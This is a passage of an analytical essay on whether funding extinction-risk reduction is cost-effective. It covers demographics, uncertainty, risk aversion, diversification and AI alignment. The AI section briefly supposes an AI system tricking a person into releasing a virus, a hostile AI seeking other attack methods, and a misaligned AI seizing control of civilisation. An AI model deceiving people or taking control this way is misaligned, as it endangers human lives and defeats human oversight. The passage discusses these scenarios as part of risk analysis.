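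The estimate also depends on how quickly the population grows in space. Christian Tarsney modelled a civilisation that starts to spread through the galaxy within a thousand years at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, spending $1 million on preventing extinction does more good than spending it on global health if extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad assumes instead that settlers need a thousand years to fill each new planet before anyone moves on to another. This slows the expansion twentyfold and lowers the threshold to about 0.15% per century.

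One objection is that groups with many children will make up a growing share of the population until the total grows again. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling quickly even in those groups, and that children often don't share their parents' attitude to family size. His answer is more convincing for the next two centuries than for the next two thousand years. Low fertility is only a few decades old in most countries, and nobody knows whether it will last for sixty generations. A 1% chance that the population settles at a billion and stays there for a million years would alone add 100 billion expected lives, several times Geruso and Spears's total. Thorstad also concedes that digital minds designed to multiply might fill the available space even if humans never would.

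### How far the results spread

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán models time in years instead of centuries and lets both risk and value change over time. He also varies persistence, the number of years a programme keeps risk down.

In his worked example, extinction risk is about 0.22% a year for a century, or 20% in total, and 0.01% a year after that. A programme that halves the risk for five years raises the chance of surviving those years by about 0.55 percentage points. The future that follows is worth a little under 5,200 years like the present, so the programme is worth 28.6 years of life for the whole world.

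He then combines four paths for risk with five for value. Risk can stay constant, fall after one time of perils, fall but rise again in a second dangerous period (a second "great filter"), or decline gradually. Value can stay constant, grow linearly, grow with the square or the cube of time, or follow a logistic curve, which rises very fast and then levels off. Cubic growth roughly models a civilisation spreading through space in all directions. The table shows the value of removing 0.01% of the risk for five years, measured in years of the present world's value.

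| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.007 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The largest value is about a hundred million times the smallest, although the programme does the same thing in every cell. The smallest value is equivalent to about four hours of life for everyone on Earth.

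Low future risk and growing value reinforce each other. A time of perils makes the programme about 18 times as valuable as constant risk does if value stays constant, and about 160,000 times as valuable if value grows cubically. The factor of 18 is much smaller than Thorstad's 2,000 mainly because a later risk of 0.01% a year is about 1% a century. A second dangerous period lowers the value by only about a fifth, so the case for the programme doesn't depend on humanity never being in danger again.

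How long a programme lowers risk matters less than these assumptions. With constant risk and value, a programme that works for 50 years is worth almost ten times as much as one that works for five, but one that works for 2,000 years is worth only about nine times as much as one that works for 50, because humanity may not survive to benefit from the later years. Muñoz Morán suspects that few programmes will lower risk for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and because somebody else might have done the same thing a little later.

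He does not say how likely each combination is, so the table cannot be used to calculate the programme's expected value. Cubic growth, for instance, may never happen. The models also leave out futures with negative value and catastrophes that kill only part of humanity.

The spread in estimates of the future's value matters less to a funder who has already decided to work on extinction. Two programmes that act over the same few years protect the same future, so its value multiplies both equally and cancels out when the funder compares them. A foundation can therefore choose between vaccines and arms control without knowing whether value will grow with the cube of time. It does need to know this to compare either one with malaria nets, or with work to improve the future rather than make it more likely.

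### Is extinction uniquely worth preventing?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the last two was much greater than the difference between the first two, because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would prevent every later generation from existing. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept his ethics but question whether the population would recover from a 99% loss. Their paper appeared in 2025 as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*.

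One way to compare catastrophes is by their long-term value ratio, which is the percentage of all present and future lives that would be lost, divided by the percentage of present lives that would be lost. For extinction, the ratio is 100/100, or 1. If a catastrophe kills 10% of people and the population soon recovers, the ratio is close to 0. If the population instead stays 10% smaller forever, the ratio is 1, and if it stays 20% smaller forever, the ratio is 2.

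The ratio measures cost-effectiveness only if governments have already divided their money so that an extra dollar saves the same number of present lives whichever catastrophe it is spent on preventing. Suppose an extra $1 million would save 100 of 8 billion lives in expectation either way. Spending it on preventing extinction would lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 80 million. Spending it on preventing a catastrophe that kills 10% of people would lower the probability of that catastrophe by 1 in 8 million, because it kills a tenth as many. If the population never recovered from the smaller catastrophe, both uses would protect one 80-millionth of the future, so preventing extinction would not be a better use of the money.

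Whether the population recovers depends on why people have children. In a summary of the chapter, Alexandrie distinguishes catastrophes that kill people but leave factories and land intact, such as pandemics, from those that destroy everything in equal proportion.

| Model | What determines births | Recovery if only people die? | Recovery if everything shrinks equally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social determinants | Ideas about the right family size | No | No |
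| Barro-Becker | Wages, wealth and the cost of raising children | Not guaranteed | No |
| Malthusian | Natural resources | Yes | No |

In the Malthusian model, survivors of a catastrophe have more land each, so they can feed more children until the land is full again. In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use for modern fertility, a shortage of workers raises wages. Parents can then afford more children, but they also lose more pay when they take time away from work, and the population may fall even further below its old path. If a war destroyed half the people, half the machines and half the farmland, each survivor would have as much to work with as before. Families would have the same number of children as they would have had without the war, so the population would stay at half the size it would otherwise have been.

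Even the Malthusian model doesn't fully support Parfit's priority. If resources limit the population, permanently increasing the supply of resources would also increase the number of people who ever live, and might do so more cheaply than preventing extinction.

Parfit's defenders can answer that these models describe how families behave over decades or centuries, while his argument is about millions of years. Over that time, people may well fill whatever space and resources they have, as the Malthusian model predicts. If so, a war this century would have little effect on the population of the distant future, while extinction would still be permanent. But this reply is hard to reconcile with Thorstad's demographic evidence, since it works only if today's low fertility is temporary.

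The assumption about governments is also doubtful. Governments have dealt with floods, epidemics and regional wars but never with extinction, and they may neglect it even if only present lives count. If an extra dollar spent on preventing extinction saves three times as many present lives as one spent on preventing smaller catastrophes, preventing extinction should come first unless the smaller catastrophes have a ratio above 3.

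Funders can seldom fund protection against extinction alone. Better vaccines and faster detection of new diseases lower the chances of pandemics that kill 1% of people, half of people or everyone. An estimate that counts only extinction leaves out part of the benefit, and may leave out most of it if the population would not recover from the less deadly pandemics.

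## What if the probabilities cannot be pinned down?

The value of preventing extinction this century depends mostly on the risk in later centuries, which nobody can measure. One response is to assign probabilities to several possible levels of risk and take an average, but the result depends heavily on whether we average the risks or the value of the future under each one.

### Averaging over levels of risk

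Suppose that after this century the risk of extinction will be either 10% in every century or 0.1% in every century. A funder thinks the higher figure has a 90% chance of being right and the lower one a 10% chance. A constant risk of 10% gives humanity an expected 10 centuries, counting the one in which it dies out, and a constant risk of 0.1% gives it 1,000. The expected length of the future is therefore

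0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109 centuries

If the funder averages the two risks first, she gets 9.01% per century, which gives humanity only about 11 centuries. A programme that raises the chance of surviving this century by one percentage point would then be worth 0.11 centuries instead of 1.09.

The figure of 109 is right if the risk is permanently high or permanently low and we don't know which. Each century that humanity survives is then evidence that the risk is low. After 20 centuries of survival, the probability that the risk is low would have risen from 10% to 47%, and after 50 centuries to 95%. Averaging the risks first ignores this evidence. It would be correct only if each century independently had a 90% chance of being dangerous, because surviving one century would then be no evidence about the risk in the next.

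The optimistic possibility contributes 100 of the 109 centuries, although it has only a 10% chance of being true. Doubling the pessimistic risk to 20% would shorten the expected future by less than five centuries, while halving the probability of the optimistic possibility would shorten it by almost 50. If the funder also gave a 1% probability to a risk of 0.001% per century, that would add about 1,000 centuries. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the most optimistic model she takes seriously and the probability she gives it, and she usually has the least evidence for that probability.

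### Small chances of vast futures

Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, gives several reasons to distrust predictions about the distant future. Experts sometimes predict political and economic events little better than chance, and forecasts become less accurate over longer time spans. In a chaotic system, small errors about the present grow into large errors about the future. It is also hard to find anyone in history who correctly predicted the effects of their choices centuries later.

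His model of space settlement from the last section tests how much this matters. He assumes that events which cancel the effect of today's work happen at a constant yearly rate. For example, a later catastrophe might kill everyone anyway, or another civilisation might have replaced humanity if humanity had died out. The effect of preventing extinction now therefore fades exponentially, while the number of stars that settlers can reach grows roughly with the cube of time. The fading eventually outweighs the growth, but a great deal of value can build up first. Over much of the range of cancellation rates, a rate ten times lower makes the work about ten thousand times as valuable.

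Tarsney deliberately makes the cautious assumption that $1 million raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by only 2 in 100 trillion. Even so, work to prevent extinction does over 40 times as much expected good as the near-term alternative if we give just a 1 in 1,000 chance to space settlement and a 1 in 1,000 chance to the cancellation rate being one in a million per year or less. If humanity stays on Earth, the two are equal when the cancellation rate is on the order of 1 in 100 million per year.

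Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that it may depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. With more generous assumptions, that probability could be 10⁻⁸ or more. Monton's threshold for ignoring small probabilities, 1 in 2 quadrillion (5 × 10⁻¹⁶), lies between the two, so even someone who accepts it can't tell whether to ignore the far future.

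The calculation also assumes that a settled galaxy would not be bad. Extreme models in either direction can determine the average, so a small probability of a vast and miserable future could dominate the estimate just as easily.

### Why the best-looking programme is probably overrated

Estimates of what programmes achieve have a different problem, which is that the highest estimate in a group tends to be too high. Suppose ten programmes would each lower extinction risk by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) per billion dollars. An assessor's estimates are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of half a basis point. The highest of the ten estimates will then average about 1.8 basis points, or about 4 if the standard deviation is two basis points.

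The highest estimate tends to be too high, even if the assessor judged each programme without bias, because a programme is more likely to come first if the assessor happened to overestimate it. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It is worst when there are many candidates and little evidence about each, as in work on extinction. According to Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, researchers typically say that an effective project lowers existential risk by between 0.1 and 10 basis points per billion dollars, a hundredfold range.

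The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, meaning what we would have expected of such a programme before assessing it. If the true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution, the adjusted estimate is

prior mean + w × (raw estimate − prior mean)

where w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. In the table, the true values have a mean of 1 basis point and a standard deviation of 1.

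| Programme | Raw estimate | Standard deviation of the error | w | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative | 5 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Well studied | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The speculative programme looked twice as good, but after the adjustment the well-studied one is clearly better.

The result depends on the shape of the prior. If programmes differ by factors of ten, it makes more sense to shrink the logarithms of the estimates. Suppose about two thirds of programmes lie within a factor of three of 1 basis point, and typical errors are a factor of ten for the speculative programme and about 25% for the well-studied one. The adjusted medians are then 1.4 for the speculative programme and 2.4 for the well-studied one, much as before. But the expected values are 2.3 and 2.5, because the small chance that the speculative programme is extraordinarily good almost makes up for the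 weak evidence.

A foundation can base its prior roughly on the results of earlier grants, but nobody has a record of earlier civilisations' futures from which to form a prior about the value of survival.

### Ranges instead of single probabilities

The funder who gave the low risk a 10% probability might admit she could just as well have said 1% or 50%. Some philosophers think she should then use the whole range, an approach known as imprecise probability. The expected length of the future would range from about 20 to 505 centuries, and the programme that adds one percentage point to the chance of survival would be worth between 0.2 and 5 centuries.

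Maximality, one rule for choosing with such ranges, permits any option unless another has a higher expected value under every probability in the range. If the funder could instead spend the money on something worth one century, she may choose either, because the extinction programme is better at one end of the range and worse at the other. If the alternative were worth only 0.1 centuries, she would have to fund the extinction programme.

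The rule can also be strict within a field. If two programmes cost the same, and one raises the chance of survival by two points and the other by one, the first is better everywhere in the range, so she may not choose the second. This holds only if survival is good throughout the range. If the range includes futures that are bad on balance, the weaker programme does less harm at that end, and she may choose either.

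In 2016, Hilary Greaves distinguished two ways of being clueless about an act's consequences. Helping someone across the road slightly changes the timing of many later events, and so changes who is born. One of those people might be a tyrant, but a tyrant is just as likely to be born if we don't help, so we can ignore the possibility. She thinks other cases are harder. Malaria nets save children, but they may also affect population growth, politics and the environment, and we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad results. Those reasons don't obviously cancel, and we have no clear way to weigh them.

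Andreas Mogensen applied maximality to this problem. He argued that if all the long-term effects count and our probabilities are imprecise enough, we can't say that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation is better than giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Most people who try to compare charities find that conclusion very hard to accept.

DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that we can't even list all the futures that matter, let alone assign them probabilities, because we haven't thought of many of them. He doesn't assume that the unknown effects of our actions are bad, but he sees no reason to assume that they cancel out either. He concludes that someone who cares impartially about all consequences should suspend judgement about which strategy is better overall.

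Critics find this paralysing. If neither funding a vaccine nor doing nothing is better, a foundation could start the project this year and abandon it next year without new evidence. It would waste the money, yet neither choice would break the rule. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the argument removes only one kind of reason for acting. People can still be guided by honesty, compassion and other values that don't depend on the total consequences. This answers the charge that nothing matters, but it offers little help to a foundation that aims to protect the long-term future.

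*How does diversification follow?*, a reply to DiGiovanni, compares us to a chess player, who can have a good reason to defend her king without knowing whether a grandmaster who could calculate everything would make the same move. DiGiovanni answers that without this ideal standard, the choice of which reasons to follow becomes arbitrary. The comparison also leaves out that chess players learn which reasons to trust from the results of many games, and nobody has seen the result of an attempt to influence the next million years.

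Another response, developed in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), is to leave out the consequences we are clueless about and decide on the rest. For example, we may know that a malaria net is good for the children who sleep under it but have no idea whether it is good for people in the year 5000. We would set the distant people aside and provide the net. The method can produce circular rankings, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural extension of the method to sequences of choices prevents such rankings from leading people step by step into a loss.

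DiGiovanni doubts there is a principled way to decide which consequences to group together before setting some aside. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* proposes grouping them by person, because what happens to each person matters morally in its own right. The dispute is unsettled, and in June 2026 Tremlett and Aldred (*Announcing*) offered $7,000 in prizes for essays and comments on DiGiovanni's argument, with up to $50,000 more for an exceptional entry, such as an original solution.

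Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours work with near-term benefits over longtermism. Funders may still have reason to try to prevent extinction, because it would also kill everyone alive today. In work that Clatterbuck describes, her colleague Laura Duffy counted only effects over the next 120 to 180 years. She found that projects that lower risk by less than 1.5 basis points per billion dollars were roughly comparable to malaria nets, and that projects that lower it by much more were 10 to 50 times as cost-effective as the nets. These figures depend on uncertain estimates of what money achieves, but not on the value of the distant future.

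### Could caution favour extinction?

Funders with precise probabilities may still disagree about how to use them. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, accepts the longtermist's values but replaces expected value with a rule that gives more weight to bad outcomes. He presents the result as a challenge to longtermism, but says he doesn't know what conclusion to draw and hopes the paper won't change where anyone donates.

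He considers four futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life. The last column shows each future's weight under his moderately risk-averse rule.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
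| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The weights come from a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which transforms the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome, rather than the outcome's own probability. Here the transformation raises that probability to the power of 1.5. The best future's weight is therefore (1/100,000)^1.5. The worst future's weight is one minus the transformed probability of avoiding it, or 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1.5. The best future is a hundred times as likely as the worst but receives only about a fifth as much weight.

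This degree of caution isn't extreme. A birdwatcher who followed the same rule would consider a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species, and otherwise none, as good as seeing about 35 for certain.

Suppose a charity lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and makes the other three futures more likely in proportion. By expected value, it adds about a billion happy years. Under the risk-averse rule, it makes the prospect worse by the equivalent of about 9 million happy years, because the extra chance of a miserable future outweighs everything else. Under the same rule, an imaginary charity that worked towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity would make the prospect better.

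Pettigrew adds an argument meant to apply even to people who are not risk-averse themselves. In his example, a mountaineer leading seven others, all roped together, must decide without consulting them whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. She knows that five of the eight climbers would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a choice that could seriously harm others should give extra weight to the cautious among them. Since many present and future people are risk-averse, he suggests that choices about humanity's survival should be cautious too.

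His result depends heavily on the probability of the miserable future, which nobody can estimate. If that probability were 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10 million, and his other figures stayed the same, preventing extinction would be better again, even for people much more cautious than he assumes. The result also depends on how good or bad the futures are. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future three times as good and left the miserable one unchanged, someone using the power of 1.5 would favour survival. At a power of 1.6, the happy future would have to be about nine times as good.

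Other critics reject the rule itself. Few people would end the world to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of a terrible future when a wonderful one was a hundred times as likely, so the rule may not describe ordinary caution. But maximising expected value would also mean doing things most people would refuse, such as letting a million people die for a tiny increase in the chance of a vast future, so counterintuitive results alone don't favour either rule.

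The argument from the mountaineers is weaker. A utilitarian who is neutral about risk can agree that frightening or overruling people does harm, and still deny that she should adopt their attitude to risk. Anyone who accepts moral limits on what we may do to others can refuse to hasten extinction without deciding which rule is correct.

Pettigrew's case does show that caution need not favour extinction work. Clatterbuck notes that people who particularly want to avoid the worst outcome often assume that this is extinction. If it is instead a long and miserable future, they may have more reason to improve the future than to make a long future more likely. Pettigrew finds that at a power of 1.5, fairly modest improvements in the odds of good futures over bad ones make preventing extinction the better choice, but at a power of 2 the improvement has to be very large.

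### What spreading the money protects against

The effect of a set of extinction programmes is roughly

(x1 + x2 + … + xn) × V

where each x is the amount by which one programme raises the chance of survival, and V is the value of the future if humanity survives. If the errors in the x's are independent, they partly cancel when a funder supports many programmes. An error in V affects every programme in the same way, so adding more programmes doesn't reduce it.

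Suppose a funder can put all her money into one programme or divide it among five others. The single programme has a 50% chance of raising the probability of survival by 0.5 percentage points and otherwise does nothing. Each of the five has an independent 50% chance of raising that probability by 0.1 points. The expected gain is 0.25 points either way. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the future is good on balance and a 20% chance that it is bad.

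| Result | One programme | Five programmes |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 50% | 3% |
| Survival more likely, future good | 40% | 77.5% |
| Survival more likely, future bad | 10% | 19.4% |

Spreading the money almost eliminates the chance of achieving nothing. It also nearly doubles the chance of making a bad future more likely, although it will usually raise that likelihood by less than a single successful programme would. Funding vaccines, arms control and asteroid detection together does not show whether survival is good in expectation.

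The same applies to mistakes about the size of V. If the optimistic model of long-term risk is wrong and the future will last 10 centuries instead of 109, the funder has overestimated the value of every programme about elevenfold, and all of them could be worse than malaria nets.

To protect against this, the funder needs some programmes whose value doesn't depend on the long-term future, or depends on it differently. Some programmes to reduce extinction risk partly meet this condition. Clatterbuck suggests, stressing that she is speculating, that protective equipment and air filtration are good choices for cautious funders. They are unlikely to cause a pandemic, have fairly predictable effects, and help against ordinary diseases even if no extinction-level pandemic comes. She rates the search for dangerous new viruses much lower, because the findings could help someone cause a pandemic.

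Near-term benefits mean the funder's money does some good even if she was wrong about the distant future, but they don't cancel the distant effects. If survival turns out to be bad, a successful air filtration programme will still have made survival more likely. Malaria nets have the same problem, since Greaves's argument about unknown long-term effects began with ordinary charity. The funder can treat the nets as a hedge if she sets those effects aside, but if she counts them, she has only added another programme whose total value she doesn't know.

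## What place does AI alignment have in the portfolio?

AI alignment is work to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. A funder who assesses it the same way as vaccines or arms control will probably misjudge its value, for three reasons. First, advanced AI could make the other risks larger or smaller, and might end the time of perils. Second, if alignment fails, the result may be a civilisation of machines rather than an empty planet. Third, forecasters disagree more about the risk from AI than about the other risks.

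### Estimates of the risk from AI and from other causes

Two older sets of estimates cover all the main risks. Toby Ord published one in *The Precipice* in 2020. The other comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar describes the tournament, which had 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts). The table gives the superforecasters' median answers.

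| Risk | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Other natural risks | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
| All risks | 16.7% | 1% | 9.05% |

The tournament defined "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people being left, and "catastrophe" as more than 10% of people dying within five years. Ord's category is broader than extinction. The tournament's AI experts rated the risk from AI much higher than the superforecasters did, at 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe.

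Ord and the superforecasters both consider AI the most likely cause of extinction, but they rank engineered pathogens and nuclear war differently. Ord thinks engineered pathogens are 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters think nuclear war is about seven times as dangerous as engineered pathogens. The superforecasters also think nuclear war is more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe that most people would survive.

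More recent estimates are mostly about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers an expert panel gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel considered one scenario of slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and one of rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech technology site Smartmania, gives the results of a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. All the answers below are medians.

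| Group and date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | Catastrophe of that size from any cause, by 2100 | 15% with rapid AI progress |
| 59 people attending a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity from any cause, before 2100 | 25% |
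| 1,489 AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent severe disempowerment of humanity | 10% |

Permanent disempowerment means people lose control of their future for good, though they may survive. One person at the summit put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought the chance of disempowerment was significant.

Some individuals give higher figures for extinction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss.

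### Why forecasters differ by orders of magnitude

The answer format explains part of the spread. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* points out that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds (1 in X) instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the format probably affected experts and superforecasters less, but he had no data on this.

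The estimates also depend on who takes part. Most people who attend a summit on existential risk already believe the risk is serious. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a priority, and about 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had been to one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. AI Impacts received responses from only about a tenth of the researchers it contacted.

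In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to look for deeper causes of their disagreement. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how they spent eight weeks reading, arguing and revising their forecasts of whether AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

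Both groups thought that AI would very probably surpass humans in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would be far more capable than people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. But the worried group put the chance of AI severely harming humanity over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%, so much of their disagreement was about speed.

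The two groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group had in mind the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

The record so far slightly favours those who expect fast change. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in 2022 superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. But participants with more accurate short-term forecasts were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks. Faster progress would not close the gap either. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070.

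Some AI experts may be sceptical of existential risk from AI because they don't know the arguments for it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 21% of those surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts knew the fewest such concepts. Their lack of concern could also explain why they knew so few, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

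A funder who can't tell which group is right can still decide by weighting their estimates. If she gives the worried group of 2023 only a 10% chance of being right, and the sceptics 90%, her estimate of the risk from AI is about 2.1%, almost 30 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction from nuclear war. But almost all of that 2.1% comes from the worried group's estimate, just as the expected length of the future depended on the most optimistic model.

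### AI may come before the other risks

Under the product rule, the order of the risks does not affect the total chance of survival. A 20% risk of extinction from AI removes a fifth of the long-term value of pandemic work, whether AI would kill everyone in 2035 or 2095. Timing still matters because advanced AI may change what the other programmes can achieve, and because a funder can wait to see whether it does.

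Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction by 2050, a 50% chance of making pandemics easy to contain by then, and a 30% chance of doing neither. Two pandemic programmes cost the same, but one removes a percentage point of risk before 2050 and the other removes a point afterwards. The earlier programme keeps its long-term value unless AI causes extinction, so it has an 80% chance of mattering. The later one matters only if AI does neither, which has a 30% chance, so it is worth three eighths as much. A funder could also keep the money for the later programme and decide in 2045 whether the programme is still needed.

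Funders who expect powerful AI soon should therefore prefer air filtration they can install now to a research institute that will produce results in thirty years. Participants in the 2026 summit did expect it soon, giving a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AI that can do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Other forecasters spread the danger over a longer time. The 2026 panel's median forecast for an AI-related catastrophe, assuming rapid progress, is 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The superforecasters of 2022 expected less than a tenth of this century's risk of extinction from AI to fall before 2050. A funder who agrees with them has little reason to favour programmes that act early.

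### AI can raise or lower the other risks

Capable AI could help someone make a pathogen. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines an AI system tricking a person into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks this would be far harder than it sounds because the order of the steps, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right. He points out that drug design would be easy if a good blueprint were enough.

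If Larsen's scenario is possible, an assessor must decide whether such an event counts as an AI catastrophe or a pandemic. Some of the 2026 panellists thought AI was becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others regarded pandemics and nuclear war as substantial risks in their own right. The median panellist attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. An assessor who adds an AI estimate from one source to a pandemic estimate from another may count the same deaths twice.

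The overlap also makes pandemic work more valuable than it would be if it reduced only ordinary pandemic risk. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk of extinction, including 3 percentage points from engineered viruses, and other pandemics carry a 1% risk. Better protection would stop half of all these viruses, but a hostile AI system would find another method in half of the cases where its virus failed. The protection would therefore remove 0.5 percentage points of ordinary pandemic risk and 0.75 percentage points of AI risk. An assessor who listed the two risks separately and counted only the reduction in ordinary pandemic risk would capture two fifths of the total benefit.

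Aligned AI might lower the other risks by speeding up vaccine research or detecting attacks early, but the panel's answers give little sign that experts expect a large net benefit. The medians imply about 5 percentage points of catastrophic risk from causes other than AI, whether AI progress is rapid or slow. With rapid progress, the total risk is 15% and AI accounts for 10 points of it. With slow progress, AI risk is 2%, which is 30% of a total of about 7%. These figures are rough because medians from different questions may not be consistent with each other.

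Alignment alone also doesn't prevent misuse. An AI system that reliably does what its user intends will help a terrorist as readily as a doctor unless its developer has designed it to refuse. Protection against the other risks therefore depends on both whether alignment works and who controls aligned AI.

### Success could make every later century safer

If aligned AI would keep extinction risk low after this century, alignment could be far more valuable than its effect on this century's survival suggests. To see how much more, suppose AI has three possible effects this century, and all other causes together carry a 2% risk of extinction. As before, v is the value of one century of human life.

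| Effect of AI | Probability | Risk per century | Value of surviving this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and leaves nothing of value | 10% | – | – |
| AI does not change later risk | 60% | 2% | 50v |
| Aligned AI protects humanity | 30% | 0.1% | 1,000v |

The expected value of the future is 0.98 × (0.6 × 50v + 0.3 × 1,000v), or about 323v. Each programme below shifts one percentage point of probability.

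| Programme | Gain |
|---|---|
| Pandemic work lowers the other risks from 2% to 1% | 3.3v |
| AI safety work prevents extinction but leaves later risk unchanged | 0.5v |
| Alignment work replaces extinction with protective AI | 9.8v |
| Alignment work turns AI that makes no difference into protective AI | 9.3v |

Preventing an AI catastrophe is therefore worth less than the pandemic programme if it only returns humanity to a 2% risk every century. It is worth three times as much if it leads to protective AI. Alignment work can also be worth almost as much even when it prevents no catastrophe.

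The pandemic programme also relies on protective AI, because it gives humanity a better chance of surviving to benefit from it. If protective AI were impossible, and AI instead had a 90% chance of making no difference, a point of pandemic work would be worth only 0.45v and a point of AI safety 0.49v. Progress on alignment is therefore a reason to spend more on reducing other existential risks. If protective AI had a 60% chance and AI that makes no difference had a 30% chance, the pandemic programme would be worth 6.2v, almost twice its value in the table.

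These figures depend on AI lowering the risk from every source, including later AI systems. If protective AI only halved the later risk, to 1% per century, surviving would be worth 100v. Alignment work that replaced extinction with such AI would then gain about 1v per percentage point of risk reduced, and the pandemic programme would gain 0.6v. A funder who doubts that AI can end the time of perils should expect the two to gain roughly comparable value per point.

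### A civilisation of machines

The calculation above treats an AI catastrophe as the end of everything valuable. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave no civilisation, at least until another intelligent species evolved, but a misaligned AI system that took control might build a civilisation of its own. In that case, the value of preventing the takeover would be the difference between the value of humanity's future and the value of the machines' future.

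If a future run by machines would be worth a quarter as much as humanity's, averting a 1% chance of a machine takeover would be worth three quarters as much as averting a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills everyone. If the machines' future would be worth nothing, the two would be equally valuable, and if it would contain more suffering than happiness, averting the takeover would be worth more. Someone who expected machines to do as well as people would have little long-term reason to prevent a takeover, but could still want to prevent it for the sake of everyone now alive.

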